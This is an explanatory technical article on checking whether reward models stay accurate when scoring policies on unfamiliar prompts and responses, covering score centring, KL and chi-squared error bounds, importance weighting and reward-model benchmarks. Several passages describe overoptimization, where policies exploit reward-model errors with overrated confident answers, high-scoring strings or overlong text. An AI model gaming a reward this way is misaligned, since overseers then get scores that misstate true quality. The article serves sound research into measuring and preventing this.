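# Checking that a reward model stays accurate on unfamiliar inputs when it is used to score policies

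## What a reward model scores, and what "off-distribution" means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system. Developers train it on human judgments about which outputs are better, then use it in place of the human judges, who could not read everything. The outputs are mostly text. A language model writes a response to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and the reward model scores that response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models being used for instruction following, reasoning and safety throughout post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

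A reward model learns from a limited set of prompts and responses. When the policy it scores produces outputs unlike those in that set, a low score may mean that the output is poor or that the reward model is wrong about it.

### Policies, comparisons and scores

Researchers call the system that produces the outputs a *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from an agent's past actions and observations to probabilities for its next action. For a language model, this means assigning a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to each prompt x. A policy can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so its score is an average over the answers it tends to give.

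Leike and colleagues wanted to separate what a system should achieve, which the reward model captures, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns. The reward model usually learns the goal from comparisons, in which a labeller reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Labellers could grade responses instead, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that grades take more mental effort and vary more between labellers.

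To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(people prefer y to y′, given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction. The developer takes a language model, adds a final layer that outputs one number, and trains the whole model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the labeller chose. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

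The formula is an assumption about people, and it can fail. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each lead is 1, so A leads C by 2 and the formula requires 88% to prefer A to C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can fit preferences exactly only when these leads sum to zero around every cycle of responses. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores fit exactly, though a developer can still fit a reward model to the group's choices.

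Comparisons also give little information about how much better one response is than another. Casper and colleagues describe an option A that is always worth 1 and an option B that labellers value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook it. Labellers choose A more often, so A gets the higher score, although B is worth more on average.

The *true reward* is the judgment the reward model should predict, such as the considered verdict of the people whose preferences count. The *reward-model error* is the score minus the true reward, for one response or averaged over a policy's responses. This difference is meaningful only if both are on the same scale, and preference comparisons alone do not establish a shared scale.

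### Scores without a fixed zero

Adding 100 to the scores of both responses to a prompt doesn't change the difference between them, so the probabilities from the formula stay the same. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent whenever their difference depends only on the prompt. No number of comparisons can distinguish such functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

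Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *PerSPL*. For one prompt, the preferred response scores 101 and the rejected one 100. For another, the scores are 1 and 0. The reward model orders both pairs correctly, so its accuracy within prompts is perfect. But the rejected response to the first prompt outscores the preferred response to the second by 99 points, so accuracy drops to three in four when every preferred response is compared with every rejected one.

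*Centring* fixes this by subtracting the average score of a prompt's responses from each response's score. Both pairs in the example then become 0.5 and −0.5. Developers can also build centring into training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every pair towards an average of zero.

Without this step, comparisons between reward models are misleading. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 2 while another scores them −5 and −6. Both score the first response one point higher than the second, but the models differ by 8 points on each response. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own additive constant. *RewardUQ* (2026) adds that these constants inflate the spread between models, making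 them appear to disagree when they do not, and that practitioners often overlook the problem.

A centred score measures a response only relative to the responses that were averaged, so two dreadful answers can receive the same centred scores as two excellent ones. A simpler way to compare two policies is to run both on the same prompts and subtract one average score from the other, which cancels the constant for each prompt, whatever its value.

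Some scorers avoid the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a reward model trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "factually correct", has a fixed zero. Another alternative is the generative reward model, or "LLM-as-a-judge". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the developer gives an existing language model written instructions for judging, and the model writes a verdict. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) still call Bradley-Terry models the default, but they describe frontier developers moving towards judges. DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced single-number reward models with a judge that follows a rubric, and Kimi K3's developers use one that ranks candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated,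 meaning that about 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being right are right.

### What people use the scores for

Reward models are mainly used in training. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the best attainable policy unchanged, so the scores' lack of a fixed zero doesn't matter here. It also doesn't matter in best-of-n selection, where a system generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

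Developers also rank whole policies by score. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger reward model only to evaluate policies produced using smaller reward models. They reported each policy's average score and its win rate, the share of prompts on which its response scored higher than one from the policy before training.

Monitoring also requires scores to be comparable across prompts. A company might flag any live response that scores below a fixed threshold, and that threshold has to mean the same thing for a question about baking as for one about medication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score can't be read as a probability. Safety filters of this kind need a further step to convert scores into calibrated probabilities.

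Finally, a researcher can test whether a policy pursues what it was trained for by giving it prompts unlike those in its training and checking whether its responses still earn high scores from the same reward model. These prompts may also be unlike the data the reward model was trained on.

### New prompts and new kinds of response

An input is *off-distribution* for a reward model if it is unlike the prompts or responses in that model's training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this happens.

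In *prompt shift*, the prompts differ from those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons of cooking advice might have to score answers about tax forms. Lin and colleagues produced a prompt shift by training reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

*Response shift* is a change in the answers while the questions stay the same. For example, people still ask how to cook rice, but the assistant now replies with a page of bullet points and safety warnings instead of two sentences. To create this shift experimentally, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts from an existing preference dataset and had a different language model, Llama 3 8B, write new responses both before and after further preference training.

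Prompt shift usually happens because users bring new questions, but response shift also comes from training itself. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how this happens. Labellers compare responses from a starting policy, the developer fits a reward model to those comparisons, and training then changes the policy so that it scores higher. After the first update, the policy's responses already differ slightly from the ones the labellers compared, and every later update can increase the difference.

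The usual measure of this movement is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler) of the trained policy π from a reference policy π_ref, normally the starting policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], over prompts x and responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the trained policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the order matters.

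Developers commonly subtract β times the KL divergence from the average score during training, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues describe its purpose as keeping the policy near the data on which the reward model learned. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that does best under this arrangement:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Under this formula, if one response scores 1 point higher than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The score in the exponent includes the reward model's error, so a response that is overrated by 1 point gains as much as one that is really 1 point better. Training therefore moves the policy towards both good responses and overrated ones. If training goes far enough, the result is overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising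 after the true reward has stopped rising.

A small KL divergence from the reference policy does not guarantee that a policy's responses resemble those the reward model was trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that the labelled responses generally come from a source other than the reference policy. KL divergence also does not measure whether the prompts are familiar. A policy identical to the reference policy has a divergence of zero on tax questions, even if the reward model's training data contained none.

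More comparisons of the starting policy's responses do not necessarily help either. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of this kind produce the reward model that best fits those responses, which is generally not the one that would best fit the later policy's responses. Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgment exactly, a safe assumption for anything as complicated as human preferences. New comparisons of the current policy's responses do help, and developers who alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model collect them in rounds. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) notes that the policy then generates the reward model's training data, so what counts as "off-distribution" changes with each round. Casper and colleagues describe the timing of rounds as a compromise,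 because frequent rounds waste labels and rare ones let the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

### Two questions about one score

A policy's score can be evidence of whether the policy does what the reward model rewards and whether it does what people want. Leike and colleagues distinguished these questions in 2018 by separating the alignment of the policy from the alignment of the reward model.

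If the question is only what the reward model rewards, its scores are right by definition. A policy can still score poorly, for reasons that Leike and colleagues list, such as training that stalls early and too little exploration. A policy may also show goal misgeneralization, where it competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Raw scores still need a point of comparison, such as the scores of another policy's responses to the same prompts, because a lower average on new prompts may only reflect a different constant added to the scores for those prompts.

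A reward model estimates what people want, and its estimates can be wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the error in one case. They trained a small language model on 1,758 mathematics problems that it mostly failed, using a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The reward averaged 0.28 on the model's own answers, but only 17% of them were correct. They could calculate this error because the problems came with an answer key. Most requests to an assistant have no answer key, which is why developers use a reward model.

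New inputs can make both the policy and the reward model perform worse. Leike and colleagues expected this to be a bigger problem for the reward model, since a policy that breaks down can sometimes recover through further training if the reward model is still accurate. Suppose the cooking assistant starts to receive tax questions. Its responses outscored the starting policy's by an average of 1.2 points on cooking questions, but by only 0.3 on tax questions. The assistant may have improved less at tax than at cooking. Its tax answers may instead have improved just as much, but a reward model trained on recipes may score them too low. Or the assistant may give worse tax answers than the starting policy did, in a confident style that the reward model overrates. Any of these could produce the 0.3 lead, so the score alone can't show which has happened.

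## Separating a change in the policy from an error in the reward model

The 0.3 lead on tax questions has several explanations because a score combines two things, the true reward and the reward model's error. For any single response, r = r* + e, where r is the score, r* the true reward and e the error. Averaging over a set of prompts and a policy's responses to them gives

average score = average true reward + average error.

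Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define the error by comparing a policy's training objective under the reward model with the same objective under the true reward. The KL penalty appears in both and cancels, so the gap is the reward model's average error on the policy's own outputs.

The identity holds however accurate the reward model is, as long as scores and true rewards are on the same scale. The average error depends on the policy and the prompts as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can have an average error of zero on one policy's responses and −0.13 on another's.

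### Comparing two policies

Subtracting the identity for an old policy from the identity for a new one gives

change in score = change in true reward + change in error.

Suppose a reward model and a panel of people both rate an old policy's responses at 0.70 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A new policy's responses average 0.55 from the reward model and 0.68 from the panel. The reward model's average score has fallen by 0.15. If the panel's ratings are the true reward, the change in policy accounts for 0.02 of that fall and error in the reward model accounts for the other 0.13.

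Without the panel, an evaluator has two scores and four unknowns, which are the true reward and the reward model's error for each policy. Any pair of true rewards fits the scores if the errors make up the difference.

| Possible explanation | True reward, old | True reward, new | Change in true reward | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's figures | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| The policy got worse and the scores are right | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0 |
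| The policy improved and the reward model underrates it | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| The reward model overrated the old policy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.15 |

In the last row, the new score is correct and the old one was wrong. An evaluator who trusts the old score because it came from familiar outputs would miss this possibility.

Scoring more responses does not help separate a change in the policy from an error in the reward model. It only makes the measured average, which combines true reward and error, more precise. Tang and colleagues calculate how far this average can stray by chance from the policy's long-run average. For scores between 0 and 1 and one response per prompt, leaving out the KL penalty, their formula gives an upper limit of 0.09 for 1,000 prompts and 0.03 for 10,000, with 95% confidence.

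The average error can be zero even when individual scores are wrong. If a reward model overrates half of a policy's responses by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.2, the errors cancel. Further training against that reward model will favour the overrated half, and the average error will rise.

### A limit on the error from the training data

A developer without human ratings of the new policy may still know how accurate the reward model is on its training distribution. Tang and colleagues use that accuracy to put an upper limit on the reward model's average error on any other policy's outputs.

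Their proof compares how often each prompt-response pair occurs in the two settings. Let w(x, y) be the pair's probability when the new policy is in use, divided by its probability in the reward model's training distribution. A pair that has become three times as common has w = 3. The new policy's average error equals the average of w · e over the training distribution, because multiplying by w makes each pair count as often as the new policy produces it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, then gives

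|average error| ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average of e²).

The first factor, C, equals √(1 + χ²) because w averages 1 over the training distribution. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (w − 1)² over the same distribution. C is 1 if the new policy produced the training data and the prompts are the same. The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution, a measure of typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors.

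In the earlier example, the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. So w is 1.8 for the first answer and 0.2 for the second, the average of w² is 1.64, and C is 1.28. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference policy's answers, its average error on the trained policy's answers is at most 0.128.

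The bound and the two-policy identity together can sometimes show that a fall in score is partly real. Suppose the old policy produced the training data, the new policy has a C of 1.2, and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. The old policy's average error is then at most 0.05 and the new policy's at most 0.06, so the error can have changed by no more than 0.11. If the score fell by 0.15, the true reward fell by at least 0.04. If the root-mean-square error were 0.1 instead, the limit would be 0.22, and error in the reward model could account for the whole fall.

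Developers rarely know the root-mean-square error, however. Tang and colleagues point out that preference comparisons do not usually reveal it, because it depends on the true reward of each response.

### New prompts and new responses

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor is the root-mean-square ratio between how often each prompt occurs in use and how often it occurred in the labelled data. The policy factor is the same quantity computed for the responses to each prompt, taking the largest value over all prompts. A drastic change in the policy on one prompt is enough to make the policy factor large, so the product can be much bigger than C.

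Suppose that 90% of the labelled prompts were about cooking and 10% about tax, and that users now ask about each equally often. The ratio of a topic's current share to its labelled share is 0.56 for cooking and 5 for tax, which gives a prompt factor of 1.67. If the policy factor is 1.28, C is at most 2.13. Labelling more tax questions reduces the prompt factor, and labelling the current policy's responses reduces the policy factor.

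If the labelled data contained no tax questions, the ratio for tax would require dividing by zero, so C would be infinite and the bound would fail. The reward model might still score tax answers well, but its accuracy on cooking would not guarantee it.

The problem is less severe for responses. Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so the ratio between two policies always exists, though it can be enormous. A response that the starting policy would produce once in a billion attempts will almost certainly be missing from a dataset of 100,000 comparisons.

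### The bound for best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection C has a simple formula. If the n responses come from the policy that produced the reward model's training data, the selected one tends to come from the top of that policy's range. A response that outscores a fraction u of the policy's responses becomes n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives from this a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Adding 1 gives

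C² = n² / (2n − 1).

The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows both measures and the resulting bound when the root-mean-square error is 0.1.

| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence | C | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 22 | 2.2 |

An error on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, so the last figure is uninformative. The bound reaches 1 at about n = 200.

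Both formulas assume there are so many possible responses that ties are negligible. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL formula can overstate the true divergence by any amount when n is large compared with the number of possible outputs. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, best-of-1,000 selection almost always returns the higher-scoring one. The KL divergence is then 0.69 and C is 1.4, whereas the formulas give 5.91 and 22.

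Even where the formulas are exact, the bound is a worst case. The average error reaches 0.29 at n = 16 only if the error on every response is proportional to how much more likely selection makes that response. The reward model would have to score most responses almost exactly right and overrate the very highest-scoring ones by more than 0.5.

A milder assumption gives a much smaller error. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are independent and roughly bell-shaped. The best of 16 responses then scores about 0.39 above the average response. Errors account for a fifth of the variance in scores, so they contribute a fifth of this gain, about 0.08. The other 0.31 or so is a real improvement.

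*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training with a KL penalty to show that a small prediction error on the reference policy's outputs does not by itself control how good the resulting policy is. Training weights responses exponentially by score, which can magnify mild errors among high-scoring responses. A weaker penalty brings more reward if the scores are right but makes errors more harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists outputs that training has favoured in this way, such as repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated text that reward models score highly and people dislike.

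### Reusing old labels by importance weighting

The ratio w can also be used to estimate a new policy's true reward from human ratings of an old policy's responses. This method, called importance weighting or importance sampling, multiplies each old rating by w, so responses that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one count for more.

Suppose people have rated 100 of the old policy's responses. Fifty gave answer A and were rated 0.8, and fifty gave answer B and were rated 0.4, so the average is 0.6. The new policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Each A rating is weighted by 1.8 (90% divided by 50%) and each B rating by 0.2, which makes the weighted average 0.76. If the ratings are right, that is the new policy's true reward, found without anyone rating its responses. Weighting the reward model's errors on the old responses in the same way gives its average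 error on the new policy's responses.

The cost is precision. Most of the B ratings hardly count any more, so the estimate relies on fewer than 100 ratings. The *effective sample size* expresses this as a number:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is 61 in this example. It equals the number of ratings, N, if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, show that for large samples it is approximately N/(1 + χ²), which is N/C², with the same C as in the bound on the error. Ten thousand ratings of the starting policy give an effective sample size of about 1,200 for judging best-of-16 selection and about 20 for judging best-of-1,000.

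Estimates quickly become less precise as the policies diverge. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that when the logarithm of w stays close to its average, as is common, roughly e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. A KL divergence of 10 therefore requires about 22,000 rated responses, and a divergence of 20 requires about 485 million.

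Long responses make large divergences likely, because small changes accumulate over many words. Agapiou and colleagues show that when a sample consists of many independent parts that each change in the same way, C² for the whole is the value for one part raised to the power of the number of parts. If each word contributes a factor of 1.05, a response of 200 words has a C² of about 17,000, and 10,000 ratings give an effective sample size of less than one. They add that length alone does not make C² large. It can stay small if only a few parts of a long response change.

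### Why the weights can look better than they are

An effective sample size calculated from the weights in a dataset can be badly wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that carries over easily to language models. Suppose a policy has a million equally likely responses, and training produces a new policy that gives one of them half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. In 10,000 rated responses from the old policy, that one response will probably not appear, and every response that does appear will have a weight of about one half. Because the weights are equal, the calculated effective sample size is the full 10,000, even though nobody has rated the response that makes up half of the new policy's output.

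*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) likewise warns that, for language models, a high effective sample size does not guarantee coverage of the responses a new policy concentrates on.

The variance of the weighted values, another common check, has a similar weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated up to a million samples from 100 tosses of a fair coin and weighted them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even where the actual error was large enough to make the estimate unreliable. They propose instead checking the share of the total weight carried by the largest weight, averaged over repeated samples. This detected the problem in their coin example, but they show that it also fails when a new policy puts half its probability on one very rare response.

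These failures happen because the weights in a sample describe only the responses in that sample. The surest way to find out what a new policy does is therefore to draw responses from that policy.

### Retraining the reward model for the current policy

Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting to change the reward model itself. Their method, *off-policy corrected reward modeling*, retrains it on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. For a comparison between a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the weight is

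w = [π_now(y⁺ | x) · π_now(y⁻ | x)] / [π_start(y⁺ | x) · π_start(y⁻ | x)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to give one response and twice as likely to give the other, the comparison gets a weight of six. The probability of the prompt is in both the numerator and the denominator of this weight, so it cancels. The method therefore corrects for new kinds of response but not for new kinds of prompt.

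Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so they train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model with the new weights, and then continue training the policy. Each time they retrain the reward model, they also make the current policy the reference in the KL penalty, in place of the starting policy, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

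The main tests of the method used summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model, treated as the true reward, supplied the labels and judged the results. With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, standard training produced summaries that beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time. The method raised this to 71.4% with one retraining of the reward model and 73.6% with two, averaged over three runs. With a small Qwen 2.5 model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains were smaller on a chatbot task, where Qwen's win rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, did the labelling and judging, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

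Much of the gain seems to come from the change in the KL penalty. In a separate single run, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing only the reference policy for the penalty brought this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Correcting the reward model added about 1 to 4 points, which is not much given that standard training had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the three runs in the main experiment.

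The weights in the language-model experiments were also much closer to 1 than the formula requires. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also blended the two policies' probabilities in the denominator, which caps a weight at 10 before the power is applied, so no comparison could gain more than about 0.2% in weight. Comparisons that the current policy would be very unlikely to produce could lose more than that. Their proof that the corrected reward model approaches the best one for the current policy applies to the full weights, which they used only in a small two-dimensional demonstration. Less extreme settings, with powers up to 0.03, also beat standard training by 6 to 10 points.

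The method also requires the developer to know how likely the starting policy was to produce each labelled response. That is easy if the developer's own model wrote the responses, but usually impossible if they came from people or from a mixture of other companies' models.

### Why a large divergence is not evidence of error

C and the KL divergence measure how much a policy's outputs have changed, but not whether the change affects the true reward or the reward model's accuracy. Suppose an assistant used to begin one reply in a thousand with "Certainly" and now begins every reply that way, but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is 6.9 and C is about 32, more than for best-of-1,000 selection. If the word affects neither people's judgments nor the reward model's scores, the true reward and the error both stay the same.

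Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a more extreme example. They searched for a string of text that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly, then considered a policy that outputs this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chatbot Llama 2. Because Llama 2 is so unlikely to produce the string, the policy's KL divergence from Llama 2 is 13.35, but the average score rises by only about 0.026. C for this policy is a number with almost 300 digits. Yet if the true reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, changing 1% of responses cannot move its average by more than 0.01.

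Small divergences can matter more. If an assistant gives the correct dose of a medicine 99% of the time before training and 90% of the time after, the KL divergence is 0.14. If a correct dose is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the true reward has fallen by 0.09. The average score from a reward model that distinguishes the doses will also fall by 0.09, so its error will not change. If the reward model instead scores both doses as correct, its average score will stay the same and its error will rise by 0.09. The divergence is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the reward model has become less accurate.

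In theory, a reward model's average error can become very large even when the policy has barely diverged from the starting policy. Suppose that one in every 100,000 of the starting policy's responses gets a score of 10,000 by mistake. A policy that gives such a response once in 1,000 times has a KL divergence of only 0.004, but its average score is about 10 points higher. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and no gain in true reward. The chi-squared bound still holds in the example, because the mistakes make the root-mean-square error on the training distribution about 32. But a test on 10,000 of the starting policy's responses would have only about a 10% chance of including one of these mistakes.

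Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such errors in practice. They examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and those that a smaller reward model gave to 30,000 random strings. Both sets of scores were approximately bell-shaped, without extreme values. It was less clear whether Starling's scores for random strings fit this pattern. Both reward models were small by today's standards, and the absence of extreme scores suggests that there are no extreme errors but doesn't prove it. A reward model whose scores are confined to a fixed range avoids the problem.

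Divergence can still be a useful warning. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments with gold reward models in which the true reward began to fall once the KL divergence was large enough. A policy with a large divergence is therefore a good candidate for human rating, which can show how much of any change in its score comes from the policy and how much from the reward model.

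## What accuracy on held-out comparisons can and cannot show

Developers usually test a reward model on human comparisons that they kept out of its training data. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of these comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Random guessing gets 50% on average. The scores have no fixed zero, but this does not affect pairwise accuracy because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

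*Calibration error* measures how far the reward model's confidence differs from its accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1-point lead means 73% confidence, so people should prefer the higher-scoring response in about 73% of such pairs. To calculate the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the comparisons by confidence into bins, usually ten, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin. If half the pairs have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the error is 5 percentage points.

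### Shifting prompts and responses separately

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both measures on unfamiliar inputs in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a small reward model trained on English summaries by translating the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Source texts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
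|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the source texts. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the source texts with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected. Such robustness to strange prompts is not always good, because a reward model that can still pick the preferred summary without a readable source may be scoring style more than faithfulness.

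They also corrupted the summaries by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. With light corruption, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original summaries. A low calibration error is not evidence of accuracy, because a reward model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. It is also unclear whether the original human preferences still apply to heavily garbled text.

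### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which were unpublished messages people had written to chatbots. The prompts test factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and handling ties. In the first five domains, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

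Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts usefulness by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other evaluations. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The link between benchmark score and policy quality was weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, mostly those built from a different base model than the policy. The team concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

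One reason is that training needs clear differences in score as well as correct ordering. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, even if it orders them correctly. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Unstable training can also produce a poor policy, so judging a reward model by the policy trained with it can confuse problems in training with faults in the reward model, as Wang, Ou and colleagues note in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*.

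### Accuracy and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how well accuracy predicts *policy regret*, the true reward lost by optimizing against an imperfect reward model. If J(π) is a policy's average true reward, then

regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min),

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within a given KL divergence of the starting policy. Regret is 0 for the best such policy and 1 for the worst. Nobody can find these extremes for a language model, so Wen and colleagues measured the share of the possible gain that a policy achieved. If optimizing against the true reward gains 2 points and optimizing against the reward model gains 1.5, the share is 0.75.

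They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different fraction of the labels for each. Each model was used in turn as the gold reward model, whose scores count as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. They then optimized Llama 3 8B Instruct against each model, using best-of-1,280 selection and PPO without a KL penalty.

The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain achieved was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this link weak. By ordinary correlation, accuracy explained about 57% of the variation in that share for best-of-n and 41% for PPO, so reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

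Giving each prompt five responses instead of two improved the prediction slightly. The rank correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO, and other ways of comparing the two rankings raised it to about 0.68. For the same total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, extra responses per prompt improved the prediction a little for best-of-n but not noticeably for PPO. Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

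Wen and colleagues found that drawing the test responses from the same model they later optimized did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of the results. The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy on comparisons of good responses with middling ones best predicted the results of PPO, while accuracy on comparisons of middling responses with poor ones was a better predictor for best-of-n. They suggest that this is because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish between good responses.

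### A test with human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judges instead of a gold reward model. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, Frick and colleagues paired its top-scoring response to every prompt with a lower-scoring one. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more likely without generating new ones. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and a few untrained models.

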